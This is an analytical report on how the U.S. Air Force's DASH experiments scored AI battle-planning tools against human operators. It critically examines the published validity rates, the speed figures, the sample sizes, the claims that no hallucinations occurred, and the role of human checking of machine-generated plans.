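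#### Rules written in advance

Judges who decide what counts as a pass after reading the plans can change the standard, often without meaning to. They might forgive a type of mistake because an impressive tool keeps making it, or require a detail because one tool always includes it. Writing down the rule before reading the plans, with examples of passes and failures, makes the standard harder to change.

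The cross-functional team told the companies beforehand what outputs it expected, which suggests that it had at least part of a standard in mind. If the operators weren't told the same, they may have lost marks for leaving out things that the developers could build their tools to always include.

The reports on DASH 2 also show a small sign of good practice. The Department of War reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The analysts evidently knew why many of the recommendations had failed, which would have given them an easy excuse to bend their rules after the fact, but they kept the actual 70% separate from the score the tool might have had.

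#### Judges from outside the program

All three organizations that could have judged the plans had some interest in the result. The cross-functional team was testing its own model and shared a competition entry with the 805th. The Human Performance Wing is the most detached of the three, but its newsletter praises the DASH results and reports that the organizers asked the laboratory's team to lead future events.

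None of this is evidence that anyone judged unfairly. People who care about a program may be the most anxious to find its faults, because they will have to use the software, but a reader can't verify from outside whether that was true here. Experienced planners from another service, or testers with no role in the series, could have removed much of the doubt by scoring even a modest sample of the plans.

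### Studies that disclose their scoring

Other military researchers have published more about how they score AI tools, even for small studies. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) tested a tactical assistant with Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots. Three language models each answered five questions, such as why fighters gain from flying as a pair, based on a chapter of a published air combat manual. Three pilots then rated each of the 15 answers from 1 ("very inadequate") to 5 ("very adequate").

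The researchers published the average and spread of the ratings, so a reader can work out the individual scores. On the question about flying as a pair, one model averaged 4.00 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The only three whole-number ratings that give that result are 3, 4 and 5, so the pilots disagreed quite a lot about that answer. The other two models each averaged 4.67 with a standard deviation of 0.58, which means each got two 5s and a 4.

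In most respects this is a much weaker study than DASH 3. It had only three judges, and its task, explaining a textbook principle, is far easier than planning a multi-domain operation under pressure. But its readers know who the judges were and what scale they used, and can see that three opinions are weak evidence.

The Research Laboratory's own newsletter describes a second example, a project in which Air Force Academy cadets studied how people come up with military inventions, such as a way to communicate silently. Participants worked alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Experts rated the ideas separately for originality, effectiveness and how easy they would be to put into practice. Ideas developed with AI tended to be more original but less practical.

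A single pass-or-fail label would have hidden that result. The DASH 3 label could do the same because it combines viability and tactical validity. Separate rates for the two would show whether the operators mostly got the fuel and timing wrong or mostly chose poor tactics. Those failures call for different remedies, since a simple calculator might fix the fuel and timing errors. The newsletter's account of the cadets' project doesn't give the number of experts or how well they agreed.

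Some experiments don't need judges. In another of the laboratory's experiments, led by Dr. Jordan Haggit, participants read intelligence reports and decided whether to stay with the current plan or alert their commander to something unusual. The researchers had decided the right answer to each case beforehand, so they could score responses against an answer key. They had also designed the AI assistant to make known kinds of errors. It spotted about 83% of the anomalies but interpreted only half of the cases correctly.

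People did better with the assistant than without it when its advice was right, and much worse when it was wrong. The researchers were surprised that studying the evidence before seeing the advice made no difference. Judging a finished plan is a different task, but the result is a reason to be careful about how machine-made plans are presented to judges. If a tool's plan comes with a fluent explanation of why it is good, even experienced judges may be too easily persuaded.

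An answer key wouldn't work for all of DASH 3, because a battle problem can have many good solutions, but it could work for parts of a plan, such as whether there is enough fuel. One team used such a measure at the 2025 DASH events for software that transcribes operators' speech. The measure, word error rate, is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The laboratory's engineers reported that a commercial system had an error rate of 17.5% on speech from the first DASH, and that their own specially trained system reduced this to 6.0%. Anyone with the recordings and a correct transcript could check those figures.

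The laboratory also has partners who routinely check whether judges agree. An article in the newsletter by two scientists at Aptima, a contractor, describes SimMD, a method for evaluating training technology that the company developed with the laboratory's support. SimMD combines ratings from operators, instructors and trainees, and includes checks on whether the raters agree. Aptima has recently used it to evaluate AI software for air battle management. The article doesn't connect that work with DASH, but it shows that one of the laboratory's partners had the expertise to check agreement between judges.

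### The organizers' case

The organizers would probably answer that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of DASH. Finney says the sprints compare processes, not vendors. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, also distinguished an experiment from a test. He told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas the squadron goes into a DASH expecting to discover things.

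Those discoveries are meant to help the Air Force decide what software to ask for. When the Air Force Research Laboratory announced the 2024 sprint, it described the intended product as "vendor-agnostic, data-informed requirements" for the people who develop and buy military systems. Those people don't need a published score sheet, since they can ask the organizers. A rough rule may also be enough for them, because even an oddly strict standard can show whether a tool helped if the same judges apply it to operators working without the tool and then with it.

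Brief public reporting is also normal for this kind of work. The laboratory's newsletter reports that experts gave the laboratory's simulated enemy pilots average scores of 70% or more, but doesn't explain how they scored them. The missing details about DASH 3 are therefore not suspicious in themselves. Secrecy is a weaker excuse than usual for leaving them out, because the organizers deliberately used unclassified problems and data. However, the 2024 report on matching effectors shows that the Air Force restricts some unclassified material too.

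The organizers' case is persuasive for comparing the same crews with and without AI. It is less persuasive for the result the Air Force chose to publicize, which compares people working without AI to the best of seven tools. That result partly reflects one vendor's performance, whatever Finney intended. It also requires a scoring rule that is both consistent and equally fair to a hurried operator's notes and a program's finished output.

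## What the 97% and 48% figures measure

Both figures are validity rates, and a validity rate is a simple fraction:

validity rate = plans judged viable and tactically valid ÷ all plans judged

Both figures measure the share of individual plans that the judges accepted. If a crew submits 50 plans and the judges accept 24, its rate is 48%. Henley gives the human figure as a share of "the options", and Breaking Defense applies the 97% to the top tool's proposed courses of action.

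"Valid" means only that a plan passed under a rule the Air Force hasn't disclosed. No official has reported that anyone played the DASH 3 plans out against a simulated enemy, so the rates don't measure whether the plans would win a battle. A plan with five trivial errors may pass while one with a single fatal error fails, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, although Breaking Defense summarized the result that way.

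Every passing plan also counts equally toward the rate, whether it is brilliant or barely adequate, and whether it is the one a crew would recommend or a backup it would never use.

### Valid plans and solved problems

Suppose a crew faces 10 problems and writes five plans for each. The judges pass three plans on each of four problems and two on each of the other six. That makes 24 valid plans out of 50, or 48%, yet the crew has at least two valid plans for every problem.

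Suppose a tool writes 100 plans for the same 10 problems and 97 of them pass. The three that fail are the only plans it wrote for the drifting ship. Its validity rate is 97%, but it has produced no valid plan for protecting the ship.

This defense of the operators works only if they wrote several plans per problem, which is uncertain. If they wrote only one per problem, a 48% validity rate means they failed to solve more than half of the problems. Henley's word "options" suggests they wrote more than one, but at around 19 minutes a problem they can't have written many detailed plans.

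If each plan had an independent 48% chance of passing, the chance of at least one valid plan among *n* would be 1 − 0.52ⁿ, or 73% for two plans, 86% for three and 96% for five. In practice, plans from the same crew share mistakes. An operator who thinks a missile flies twice as far as it does may write five plans that all fail for that reason. A valid plan among several invalid ones is also useful only if the crew can tell which one it is.

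Counting plans also gives more weight to the problems that attract the most plans. A tool might write 290 plans for an easy airstrike, all valid, and 10 for the drifting ship, only one of them valid. Its overall rate would be 291 out of 300, or 97%, but the average of its rates on the two problems, 100% and 10%, would be 55%. The choice of method matters more for software than for people, because a tool can write hundreds of plans for a single problem.

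The validity rate leaves out problems that a team overlooks. The Air Force Research Laboratory planned to count missed decision opportunities, but a missed opportunity produces no plan, so it can't lower the rate. A team that overlooked a hard problem would score better than one that tried it and failed. The Air Force has not published the count of missed opportunities for either side.

### The best tool and the whole group of operators

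The 97% figure is for the best of seven tools, while the 48% figure is for the operators as a group. Breaking Defense reported that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans, which would be true whether all seven tools beat the operators or only one did. No average or range for the other six is public.

The organizers had once planned to look at more than the top score. In its notice for the 2024 sprint on the same planning task, the Air Force Research Laboratory predicted that varying the software would produce "observable mean and variances" in performance, compared with a baseline. The mean is the average result, and the variance measures how widely the results differ. For DASH 3, those two numbers would help show whether AI tools in general can do this work or whether one company did unusually well.

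Reporting only the best score also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, because a winner is usually lucky as well as good. For example, seven equally good tools might each have 85% of their plans pass over a very long trial. If judges scored 33 plans from each tool, the average tool would get 28 passes, and luck would typically move a score by about two plans in either direction. Any particular tool would have only about a 3% chance of getting at least 32 passes, or 97%, but there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of the seven did.

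On average, the best of these seven tools would score about 93%, almost eight points above the rate they all share. If the organizers tested the winner again on new problems, they should expect about 85%.

Real tools differ in quality, so luck probably explains less of the real winner's lead than it does here. The effect also shrinks as the number of plans grows. With 3,000 plans per tool, the best of the seven would average about 86%. A reasonable adjustment for selection might lower the top tool's 97% by several points, but luck can't plausibly explain its 49-point lead over the humans. If all seven tools had a true rate of 48%, the chance that any of them would pass 32 plans out of 33 would be less than one in 100 million.

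Selecting the best crew would have raised the human score too. If seven equally good crews with a true rate of 48% each wrote 25 plans, the best crew's score would average a little over 60%. Real crews might have differed more, since the operators ranged from junior to senior. However, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the organizers rotated people through the seats, so there may have been no fixed crews to rank.

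It makes sense to focus on the best tool because the Air Force can buy it and ignore the others, whereas it can't put its best crew in every operations center. But a buyer should want the tool's score on new problems that weren't used to choose it.

### The missing sample sizes

The Air Force has not released the number of plans behind either percentage. If the percentages are ordinary fractions rounded to the nearest whole number, the judges scored at least 29 of the top tool's plans and at least 21 human plans, though the real numbers could be far larger. Twenty-nine is the smallest total that can give a percentage that rounds to 97% (28 out of 29 is 96.6%), and 21 is the smallest that can give one that rounds to 48% (10 out of 21 is 47.6%).

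A pass rate from a small sample can be far from the true rate. Suppose, as an illustration, that 12 out of 25 human plans passed. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, would be √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points. Going about two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of roughly 30% to 67% for the operators' true rate.

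The table applies the same formula to larger samples and to the top tool. All the sample sizes are invented.

| Plans judged | 95% interval for a score of 48% | 95% interval for a score of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 human, 33 machine | 30% to 67% | 85% to 99% |
| 100 of each | 38% to 58% | 92% to 99% |
| 1,000 of each | 45% to 51% | 96% to 98% |

Even in the first row, the two ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be only sampling error. But with samples that small, the true gap could be much narrower or wider than 49 points.

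These calculations assume that each plan passes or fails independently, which is optimistic. Suppose five crews each wrote five of the 25 human plans, and plans from the same crew tended to pass or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of plans by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The 25 plans then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 23% to 74%.

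A tool's failures can cluster even more tightly because the same code writes every plan. After DASH 2, the Department of War described an algorithm change that would have fixed more than two-thirds of one tool's failures. A thousand plans from one program for four problems may provide little more information than a few dozen would. Readers would need to know both the number of plans and the number of different problems to judge how reliable the 97% is.

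### Why the operators scored lower

Ohlund gave several explanations for the gap in an interview with Breaking Defense, starting with the operators' training. Most of them had trained and worked in air operations, but the trial gave them problems from other domains. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio.

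That airman may not have been typical, since the group also included senior people, but others probably lacked expertise too. DefenseScoop reported that a May 2026 experiment was the host squadron's first in which members of another military service actively participated, with Space Force personnel joining the battle management teams. So the DASH 3 crews apparently had nobody from outside the U.S., Canadian and British air forces to ask about a satellite or a drifting ship.

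A real headquarters would usually have specialists to consult on such problems, so the 48% is a poor estimate of how well one would do. How poor depends on which problems the operators got wrong. If they wrote the same number of plans for each kind of problem, they could have averaged 48% by scoring 75% on the airstrikes and rerouted aircraft and 21% on the strange signal and the ship. Missing expertise would then be the obvious explanation. But they could also have scored 48% on all four, and then time pressure or the unfamiliar data would be more likely causes.

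Breaking Defense answered this objection by saying that the AI tools hadn't taken military education courses or spent years in operations centers either. That is true of the software, but its developers had attended the organizers' sessions on the task and the expected outputs, and they worked with operators during the event. Some military knowledge could have gotten into the tools this way before anyone scored them.

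Real wars also pose unfamiliar problems, so including them in the trial doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in 2026 that the organizers set multi-domain problems "because that's the reality of the future fight". A trial of only practiced tasks would probably overstate how well crews would cope in a war. The lack of specialists does make the comparison unfair, because a commander could add them without using any AI.

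#### Forgetting the briefing

Ohlund also pointed to the operators' trouble remembering the briefing package, and told Breaking Defense that "the computer does not forget".

A gap as large as the one in DASH 3 could arise between two planners with the same tactical skill if one remembered the briefing slightly better. Suppose a plan depends on eight figures from the briefing. An operator who recalls each figure correctly 91% of the time will get all eight right in only 0.91⁸, or 47%, of plans, while one who does so 99.6% of the time will get all eight right in 97%. These recall rates are invented, and not every wrong figure would ruin a plan.

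Reliable recall is an advantage in battle, so it is fair to credit the software for it, but it is less clear that AI planning deserves the credit. A searchable table of the same figures, or a simple program that flagged wrong numbers in a draft, might have fixed many of the human plans. The organizers could have tested this by giving some operators such an aid and no AI. Without that group, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from better planning rather than better memory.

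#### The winning company's preparation

The top tool also benefited from a lot of human work. Ohlund said its developers had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives".

Normalizing data means putting it into a consistent form. If one spreadsheet gives a missile's range in nautical miles and another gives a jammer's range in kilometers, someone has to put both in the same unit before a program can compare them. Translating the narratives probably meant turning written guidance into something the program could apply. For example, a commander's wish to keep tankers out of danger might become a rule that no tanker may fly within 100 miles of a known missile battery.

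Choosing 100 miles in that example is a tactical judgment, and a person makes it before the tool starts planning. If the company's translation involved choices like this, the 97% measures its staff and software together. The operators also had the package beforehand, but as far as is publicly known, nobody turned it into clear rules and tables for them, so the comparison favored the tool in this respect.

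But military staffs also prepare for battles. A headquarters could clean up its data once and reuse it for every later problem. The Air Force could get the same benefit in a war, as long as the data and the commander's intent didn't change faster than people could translate them.

The preparation is a bigger problem for comparisons between the tools. Ohlund singled out this company, which suggests that some of the others prepared less thoroughly. If so, the winner may have had better spreadsheets but an ordinary planning method. Running the other six tools on the winner's cleaned-up data would test this, and giving the operators the same tables would make the comparison with humans fairer.

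### The claim that there were no hallucinations

Henley defines hallucinations as cases in which AI produces "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". Ohlund said the team "didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment". Taken literally, this conflicts with the 97% figure, because about 3% of the best tool's plans failed, and a plan that is not viable or not tactically valid is surely an incorrect output. The other six tools presumably produced more incorrect outputs.

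Ohlund probably meant "hallucination" in a narrower sense. People who work with AI often reserve the word for made-up content, such as an airfield that doesn't exist or a missile that isn't in the briefing package. A plan that uses real airfields but lets a tanker run out of fuel contains a different kind of mistake. Read this way, the claim is consistent with the score but less reassuring, because a plan can fail badly without containing anything made up.

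The strength of the claim also depends on how many outputs the organizers checked. As a statistical rule of thumb, if they checked *n* outputs and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3% for 100 outputs and 1% for 300. Henley doesn't say how many the organizers monitored. Some hallucinations are also easy to miss. An experienced reader would notice a made-up airfield, but would have to look up a made-up probability for a real missile to catch it.

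The risk of hallucination also depends on the type of software. Large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, are especially prone to it, while a conventional program that picks airfields from a fixed list can't invent one. Ohlund warned that language models may not be trained in military jargon and acronyms. The public accounts don't show how many of the seven tools relied on language models. If few did, the absence of hallucinations is unsurprising.

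Collins later broadened the claim from one experiment to "the experiments", but DASH 2 doesn't support the broader claim. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in September that some of DASH 2's machine-generated plans would not have worked, and The War Zone used the word "hallucinations" in its headline about the event.

### Nguyen's "80% solutions"

Nguyen, of the 964th Airborne Air Control Squadron, gave Henley the most useful published description of the tools by someone who worked with them. Nguyen was skeptical at first because building courses of action is so "difficult and nuanced", but came to see the tools as easy to use and a way to save time. That initial skepticism gives the praise some weight, although a public affairs writer chose the quotations.

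Nguyen's remark that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" is consistent with the 97% figure, because it was a rough estimate of how much of a single plan was ready. If 97 of 100 plans passed and each still needed a fifth of the work, both figures could be true. They could also describe different tools, since Henley doesn't identify the ones Nguyen meant, and Nguyen was talking about only "some" of the outputs.

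If the top tool did produce many of these 80% solutions, most must have passed, so the 97% is closer to the share of plans that were good drafts than to the share that were finished.

Nguyen described the AI's work as a starting point "to build from", so operators may have revised at least some of it during the trial. The Air Force Research Laboratory had planned to measure the human-machine team as a unit, including how "accurate or error free" its decisions were. If the judges saw the plans after operators had corrected them, the 97% partly reflects the operators' work.

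Ohlund's phrase "machine-generated recommendations" suggests that the judges scored the tools' own output, which seems more likely. If so, the Air Force has published validity rates for people without AI and for the best AI without people, but not for operators working with a tool, which is how it intends to use the software. Operators might catch the tool's few bad plans, or they might make some of its good ones worse.

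## What the speed figure measures

The speed claim for DASH 3 is based on three figures in Henley's article: people took around 19 minutes, the AI tools took under one minute, and the tools' recommendations were "up to 90% faster."

"90% faster" can mean that a job takes 90% less time, or that a worker gets 90% more done in an hour. For a job that takes 19 minutes, the first meaning cuts the time to 1.9 minutes. The second cuts it to 10 minutes, because the rate rises from about 3.2 jobs an hour to six.

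| Statement | Machine's time | Cut from 19 minutes | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% less time | 1.9 minutes | 90% | 10 |
| 90% higher rate of work | 10 minutes | 47% | 1.9 |
| Under one minute | Less than 1 minute | More than 94.7% | More than 19 |

Ohlund almost certainly meant 90% less time, because 10 minutes is far from "under one minute". The figures still don't quite match. "Up to" normally introduces a maximum, but a tool that finishes in under a minute saves more than 90%. Henley also mentions "tens of seconds", and at 30 seconds the saving would be 97%.

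Several innocent explanations are possible. Ohlund may have rounded down. The 90% may include some human time, since 1.9 minutes would leave an operator about a minute to look at the tool's output. Or the 19 minutes may cover several plans. If a crew wrote three plans in that time, each took a little over six minutes, and a 90% reduction would bring that to 38 seconds, which fits the other two statements well. The Air Force hasn't said which explanation is right, if any.

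### What the published times leave out

The tool's speed advantage per plan depends heavily on whether the crew's 19 minutes and the tool's one minute each cover one plan or several, which the published figures do not specify. If a tool takes the full minute to write ten plans and a crew takes 19 minutes to write one, the tool is 190 times as fast per plan. If the tool writes one plan in that minute and the crew writes three in 19, the tool is only about six times as fast.

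The Air Force also hasn't said which tool the "up to" figure describes. It could be the fastest of the seven, perhaps on its easiest problem. Ohlund didn't say that a single tool achieved both the speed figure and the 97% validity rate. They may not have come from the same tool, because a program that searches for longer may find better plans.

Nobody has explained when the clock started and stopped. The winning company cleaned up its data in advance, which surely took longer than a minute. The operators also read their briefing package in advance, so it may be fair to leave out both kinds of preparation. But an operator also has to read each new problem, and someone may have to enter it into a tool. If the operators' 19 minutes included reading the problem and the tools' one minute began after data entry, the comparison favored the tools.

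The one-hour limit could have had the opposite effect, making people look quicker than they were. A crew that ran out of time before finishing a plan may have had no finishing time to record. If the average covers only finished plans, it leaves out some of the slowest attempts.

### One event, three speed ratios

In DASH 2, the July 2025 trial in which software chose weapons for targets, human staff generated three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools generated ten in "roughly eight seconds", Maj. Gen. Claude reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By these figures, the AI tools were about 120 times faster in total time but about 400 times faster per plan, so the size of their advantage depends on the measure used.

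The people took 16 minutes to deliver a batch of plans and the machines took 8 seconds, so the machines were 120 times as fast. Per plan, the people took 320 seconds and the machines 0.8 seconds, which makes the machines 400 times as fast. Breaking Defense calculated the 400 figure from Claude's numbers and put it in its opening sentence.

Both sums are correct, but the 400 is harder to interpret. It counts every extra plan in full, although a commander who needs one good plan may have little use for the other nine. If all ten appear together after eight seconds, nobody gets a plan in 0.8 seconds. The 120 leaves out the value of having more plans to choose from. For a commander in a hurry, the most useful measure might be the time until the first plan worth using, which Claude didn't give.

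Ohlund gave a much lower speed figure for the same event, telling DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" and produced thirty times as many solutions. A sixteen-fold speedup would cut Claude's 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds.

The machine times in Claude's account are probably about right. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives "less than ten seconds" for a recommendation. The two most productive tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about one every 0.6 seconds, which is close to Claude's 0.8 seconds. But Claude was speaking from memory, and in The War Zone's version of his remarks he prefaced the eight seconds with "I think". If the true time was ten seconds, the speed figure falls from 400 to 320.

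The human time is less certain. Senior Airman Carranza told DefenseScoop that the entire process took about 10 minutes in the baseline run. Compared with the machines' eight seconds, that would make them 75 times as fast. Many taskings also arrived at once, so any of these human times could include minutes a tasking spent waiting for someone to start on it.

None of this fully explains the sixteen-fold figure. Ohlund may have averaged all seven tools while Claude described a fast one. Or Ohlund's figure may include the time an operator needed to read the recommendations. In that case, the time really did fall from 16 minutes to about one, and Ohlund's figure measures something different from Claude's and probably more useful.

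### Generating a plan and reaching a decision

DASH 1, in April 2025, produced an even smaller ratio because it timed people and software together. According to Henley's account of that event, Col. Cannon said the "human-machine team's average decision-making time" fell seven-fold, or 86%, when operators used the tools. The Air Force didn't publish the underlying times, so the average could have fallen from 14 minutes to two or from 70 seconds to ten.

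The 400-fold and seven-fold figures are not directly comparable, though Breaking Defense later set them side by side and called DASH 2 "radically faster". The first measures how quickly software generated options, the second measures how quickly a team made decisions, and the two events tested different tasks. The tools may have improved between April and July, but these ratios can't show by how much.

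Generation time runs from when a planner has the problem to when a plan exists. Decision time starts at the same point but continues until someone with authority chooses a plan and is prepared to act on it, so it also includes the time people spend checking, correcting, comparing and approving plans.

The Air Force intends to keep people in that process. In SIGNAL Media, Ohlund distinguished a human "in the loop", who helps build the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final decisions after a computer has made, prioritized and sequenced all the recommendations. Moving people from "in" to "on" the loop would remove some of their work, but somebody would still have to read a recommendation and decide whether to trust it. Claude expected to need a person "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans were viable. Checking may not be quick, because the mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle,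 and Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

The Air Force has not published how long anyone took to check the machines' plans in DASH 3. Checking plans could take longer than generating them. If a hypothetical tool generated ten plans in one minute and an operator needed two minutes to check each, checking them all would take 20 minutes.

| Plans checked | Total time | Compared with 19 minutes |
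|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 84% less |
| 3 | 7 minutes | 63% less |
| 9 | 19 minutes | The same |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 11% more |

An operator who checks all ten plans finishes later than a crew that wrote its own. The DASH 2 tools that generated the most solutions produced roughly 300 per problem, and checking all of those would take ten hours.

In practice, nobody would check every plan. The DASH 2 tools could rank their recommendations by how well they served the commander's intent, and Carranza said the rankings often came with explanations. An operator could check the top three and ignore the rest. The time saved would then depend on how good the ranking is, and most of the extra plans would add nothing unless the situation changed.

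The table slightly understates the tools' time advantage if a commander also wants a second person to check human plans. If the crew wrote three plans in its 19 minutes and someone spent two minutes checking each, the human total would be 25 minutes against the tool's seven. But people do some of the checking as they write a plan, and a machine's plan may also need repairs. If finishing one of Nguyen's "80% solutions" takes a fifth of the original 19 minutes, or 3.8 minutes, then generating, checking and finishing a single plan takes 6.8 minutes, which is still 64% less than the crew's 19.

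The speed figure covers only one decision, but an executable plan takes all 13 battle management steps, according to Breaking Defense. If the other 12 took 40 minutes in total, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process from 59 minutes to 41, or by 31%. Making this step instant would save only one more minute, so automating the other steps could save more.

Army researchers have the same gap in their data. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for small ground units. It trains software in a simulation of the terrain and enemy a unit expects to face, and must return results within six hours, roughly the time such a unit has to plan. A tool could meet that limit and still save its user little time. Corbett lists the "cognitive and time burden for tactical leaders" as a separate measure and leaves it to a later study with people.

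### Why the speed could matter anyway

Even a much smaller time saving than 90% could be valuable in a battle. In the earlier example with four fighters, the plan has a margin of 10 minutes if the tanker leaves immediately. If the tanker has to wait 19 minutes for a plan, the fourth fighter starts refueling with only 11 minutes of fuel left, well below its 20-minute reserve. If a tool and an operator together need seven minutes, that fighter starts with 23 minutes left and the plan works. The plan works as long as they finish within 10 minutes, whether the software takes one second of that time or one minute.

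Plans also go out of date, and a crew that has to plan again spends another 19 minutes. Ohlund argues for generating many courses of action because commanders execute only some of them and keep the others available as the situation develops. A backup plan that has already been checked could save more time than a faster program.

The benefit grows when problems arrive together. Suppose one crew receives five taskings at once and handles them one at a time. Cutting the time per tasking from 19 minutes to seven would cut the average wait for an answer from 57 minutes to 21, and the longest wait from 95 minutes to 35. Claude, who sat at a battle manager's screen at the start of DASH 3, called the experience "eye-opening" because so much information was coming in.

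Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* compares planning against an enemy to a race in which the side that gathers intelligence, decides and issues orders faster can lap the other. This is a good reason to care about decision time, but generating plans faster helps only to the extent that it shortens the whole cycle, and a quick plan that fails can waste more time than it saved.

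Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, gave the best public account of how the tools affect the amount of work finished. Sochia took part in a May 2026 trial that combined three of the Transformational Model's decisions. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), Sochia recalled that a week earlier the team had needed "50 minutes to an hour" for one tasking. With the tool, it completed five or six. Sochia then said the tool allowed "five or more additional taskings" in the time of one, which would be at least six in total, so the two counts don't quite match.

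Five or six taskings in 50 to 60 minutes is about eight to 12 minutes each, or roughly 80% less time. If the software was nearly as fast as in the 2025 trials, people must have spent most of those minutes reading, checking and deciding. The five- or six-fold gain is also much closer to DASH 1's seven-fold gain than to DASH 2's 120- or 400-fold gain, as we would expect if human work sets the limit.

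Sochia's account is one participant's recollection of one team's work, and a public affairs writer chose to publish it. The team had an extra week of practice by the time it used the tool, and the later taskings may have been easier. Sochia called the tool's options "accurate" but gave no score for the finished taskings. DefenseScoop published the same statement, so its report doesn't independently confirm it. The account does concern people and software working together, and it makes a large gain plausible, but it can't establish how large the gain was.

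Ohlund was more cautious about the May trial, telling DefenseScoop that analysts were still working on the data and that "initial trends" pointed to significantly faster decisions, without giving a number. At the next DASH, in July 2026, the Air Force Research Laboratory's assessment software covered runs with and without companies' tools, according to Henley. The software may well have recorded decision times, but the Air Force has not published any from the event.

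## Whether other Air Force trials found the same

In the other DASH trials, as in DASH 3, AI tools produced more options than people did, and sooner. But in DASH 1 and DASH 2 the machines made mistakes about as often as people, and DASH 3 is the only trial for which the Air Force has reported a machine clearly ahead on quality. Neither of the 2026 trials has a published validity rate, so it isn't publicly known whether AI tools matched the 97% in them.

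| Trial | Decision tested | What the Air Force compared | Reported quality | Left unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH 1**, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Crews without AI, then with it | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors "on par with human error" | All validity and error rates |
| **DASH 2**, July and August 2025 | Match effectors | Crews without AI and crews with it | Software error rates similar to human ones; one company at about 70% validity | Human rate, other companies' rates, rate for crews with AI |
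| **DASH 3**, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Machine plans and human plans | 97% validity for the best tool, 48% for people | Rates for the other six tools and for crews with AI |
| **MASH**, May 2026 | All three of the above, linked | Crews' work with and without the tools, by one participant's account | A "remarkable increase" in quality in the second week | All validity and error rates |
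| **DASH**, July 2026 | Recommending actions on targets; generating courses of action | Runs with and without companies' tools | None | All validity and error rates |

### Two trials without a quality gap

Col. Cannon told Henley that in DASH 1 the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. According to Breaking Defense, these ranged from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes.

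The software could have tripled the number of valid solutions without being more accurate than people. Suppose people gave 20 answers, 14 of them valid and six wrong. Software with the same error rate could produce 42 valid answers by giving 60, and the other 18 would be wrong. Cannon's phrase "on par with human error" could also mean that the *number* of errors was similar. In that case the software would have 42 valid answers and six wrong ones, a validity rate of 88% against 70% for the people.

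Breaking Defense chose the first reading and reported that quantity had risen without a loss of quality. That reading is probably right, because Ohlund later described DASH 2 similarly and explicitly mentioned error rates.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that software error rates in DASH 2 were "commensurate with human error". Ohlund gave a figure for only one company, whose validity rate was about 70% and would have risen above 90% with a single fix.

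The two most productive companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid, or about 90 per problem. At 90% validity, 600 are invalid, or about 30 per problem. Ohlund didn't say whether the company at 70% was one of those two. An operator who picked three solutions at random would have a 66% chance of getting at least one invalid solution at 70% validity, and a 27% chance at 90%.

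The tools ranked their solutions, which should help by putting bad ones near the bottom. But the software can't rank a solution lower for a mistake it can't detect. If a program ignores clouds when it chooses a weapon, it will probably ignore them when it ranks the choices too.

The 70% from DASH 2 is the most comparable earlier public figure to DASH 3's 97%, because Ohlund used almost the same label for both. Some of the rise may come from better software, since many of the DASH 2 companies continued into DASH 3. However, the 97% is from the best of seven tools, while Ohlund mentioned the company at 70% because one fix would have helped it so much. Other DASH 2 tools may have done better.

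People's validity rate probably changed as well. If people in DASH 2 made errors about as often as that company's software, their validity rate was also around 70%. On that assumption, the 49-point gap in DASH 3 reflects a 27-point rise for the machines and a 22-point fall for the people. This estimate is rough, because the human rate in DASH 2 is unpublished and the judges may have applied a different standard. But a fall would make sense, because building a whole plan around a weapon under time pressure is harder than choosing the weapon.

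In a September 2024 sprint, eight companies and one military team spent five days on the same planning decision as in DASH 3, according to the 505th Command and Control Wing. That sprint would make a better comparison, but no validity rate from it seems to be public.

### The machines' mistakes

The U.S. Air Force released its upbeat account of DASH 2 on September 19, 2025. At a conference a few days later, Maj. Gen. Claude was more guarded, saying the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts can be true because software can match people's accuracy and still produce many bad plans.

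The errors were subtle. Claude gave The War Zone the example of an infrared weapon chosen for cloudy weather. Every item in such a plan is real and the plan looks reasonable, so a reader has to know something about the sensor to spot the error. Claude therefore wanted a person to check the plans. Better software could do much of the checking, but Claude expected a human to keep deciding whether a plan was the right thing to do, even under heavy automation.

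Claude blamed the errors on the schedule, telling Breaking Defense that a two-week sprint leaves no time to build in "all the checks and balances" and that a system for real use would need a longer coding period.

One missing check can spoil many plans. Suppose a third of 6,000 solutions use infrared weapons, and cloud covers 60% of the targets. A program with no rule about cloud would produce 1,200 bad solutions from that omission alone, and correcting them would be enough to raise the share of valid solutions from 70% to 90%. Nobody has said that the fix Ohlund described involved weather. But if errors cluster like this, an operator checking the solutions could reject all 1,200 after noticing the problem once, or might accept any of them without knowing how cloud affects the sensor.

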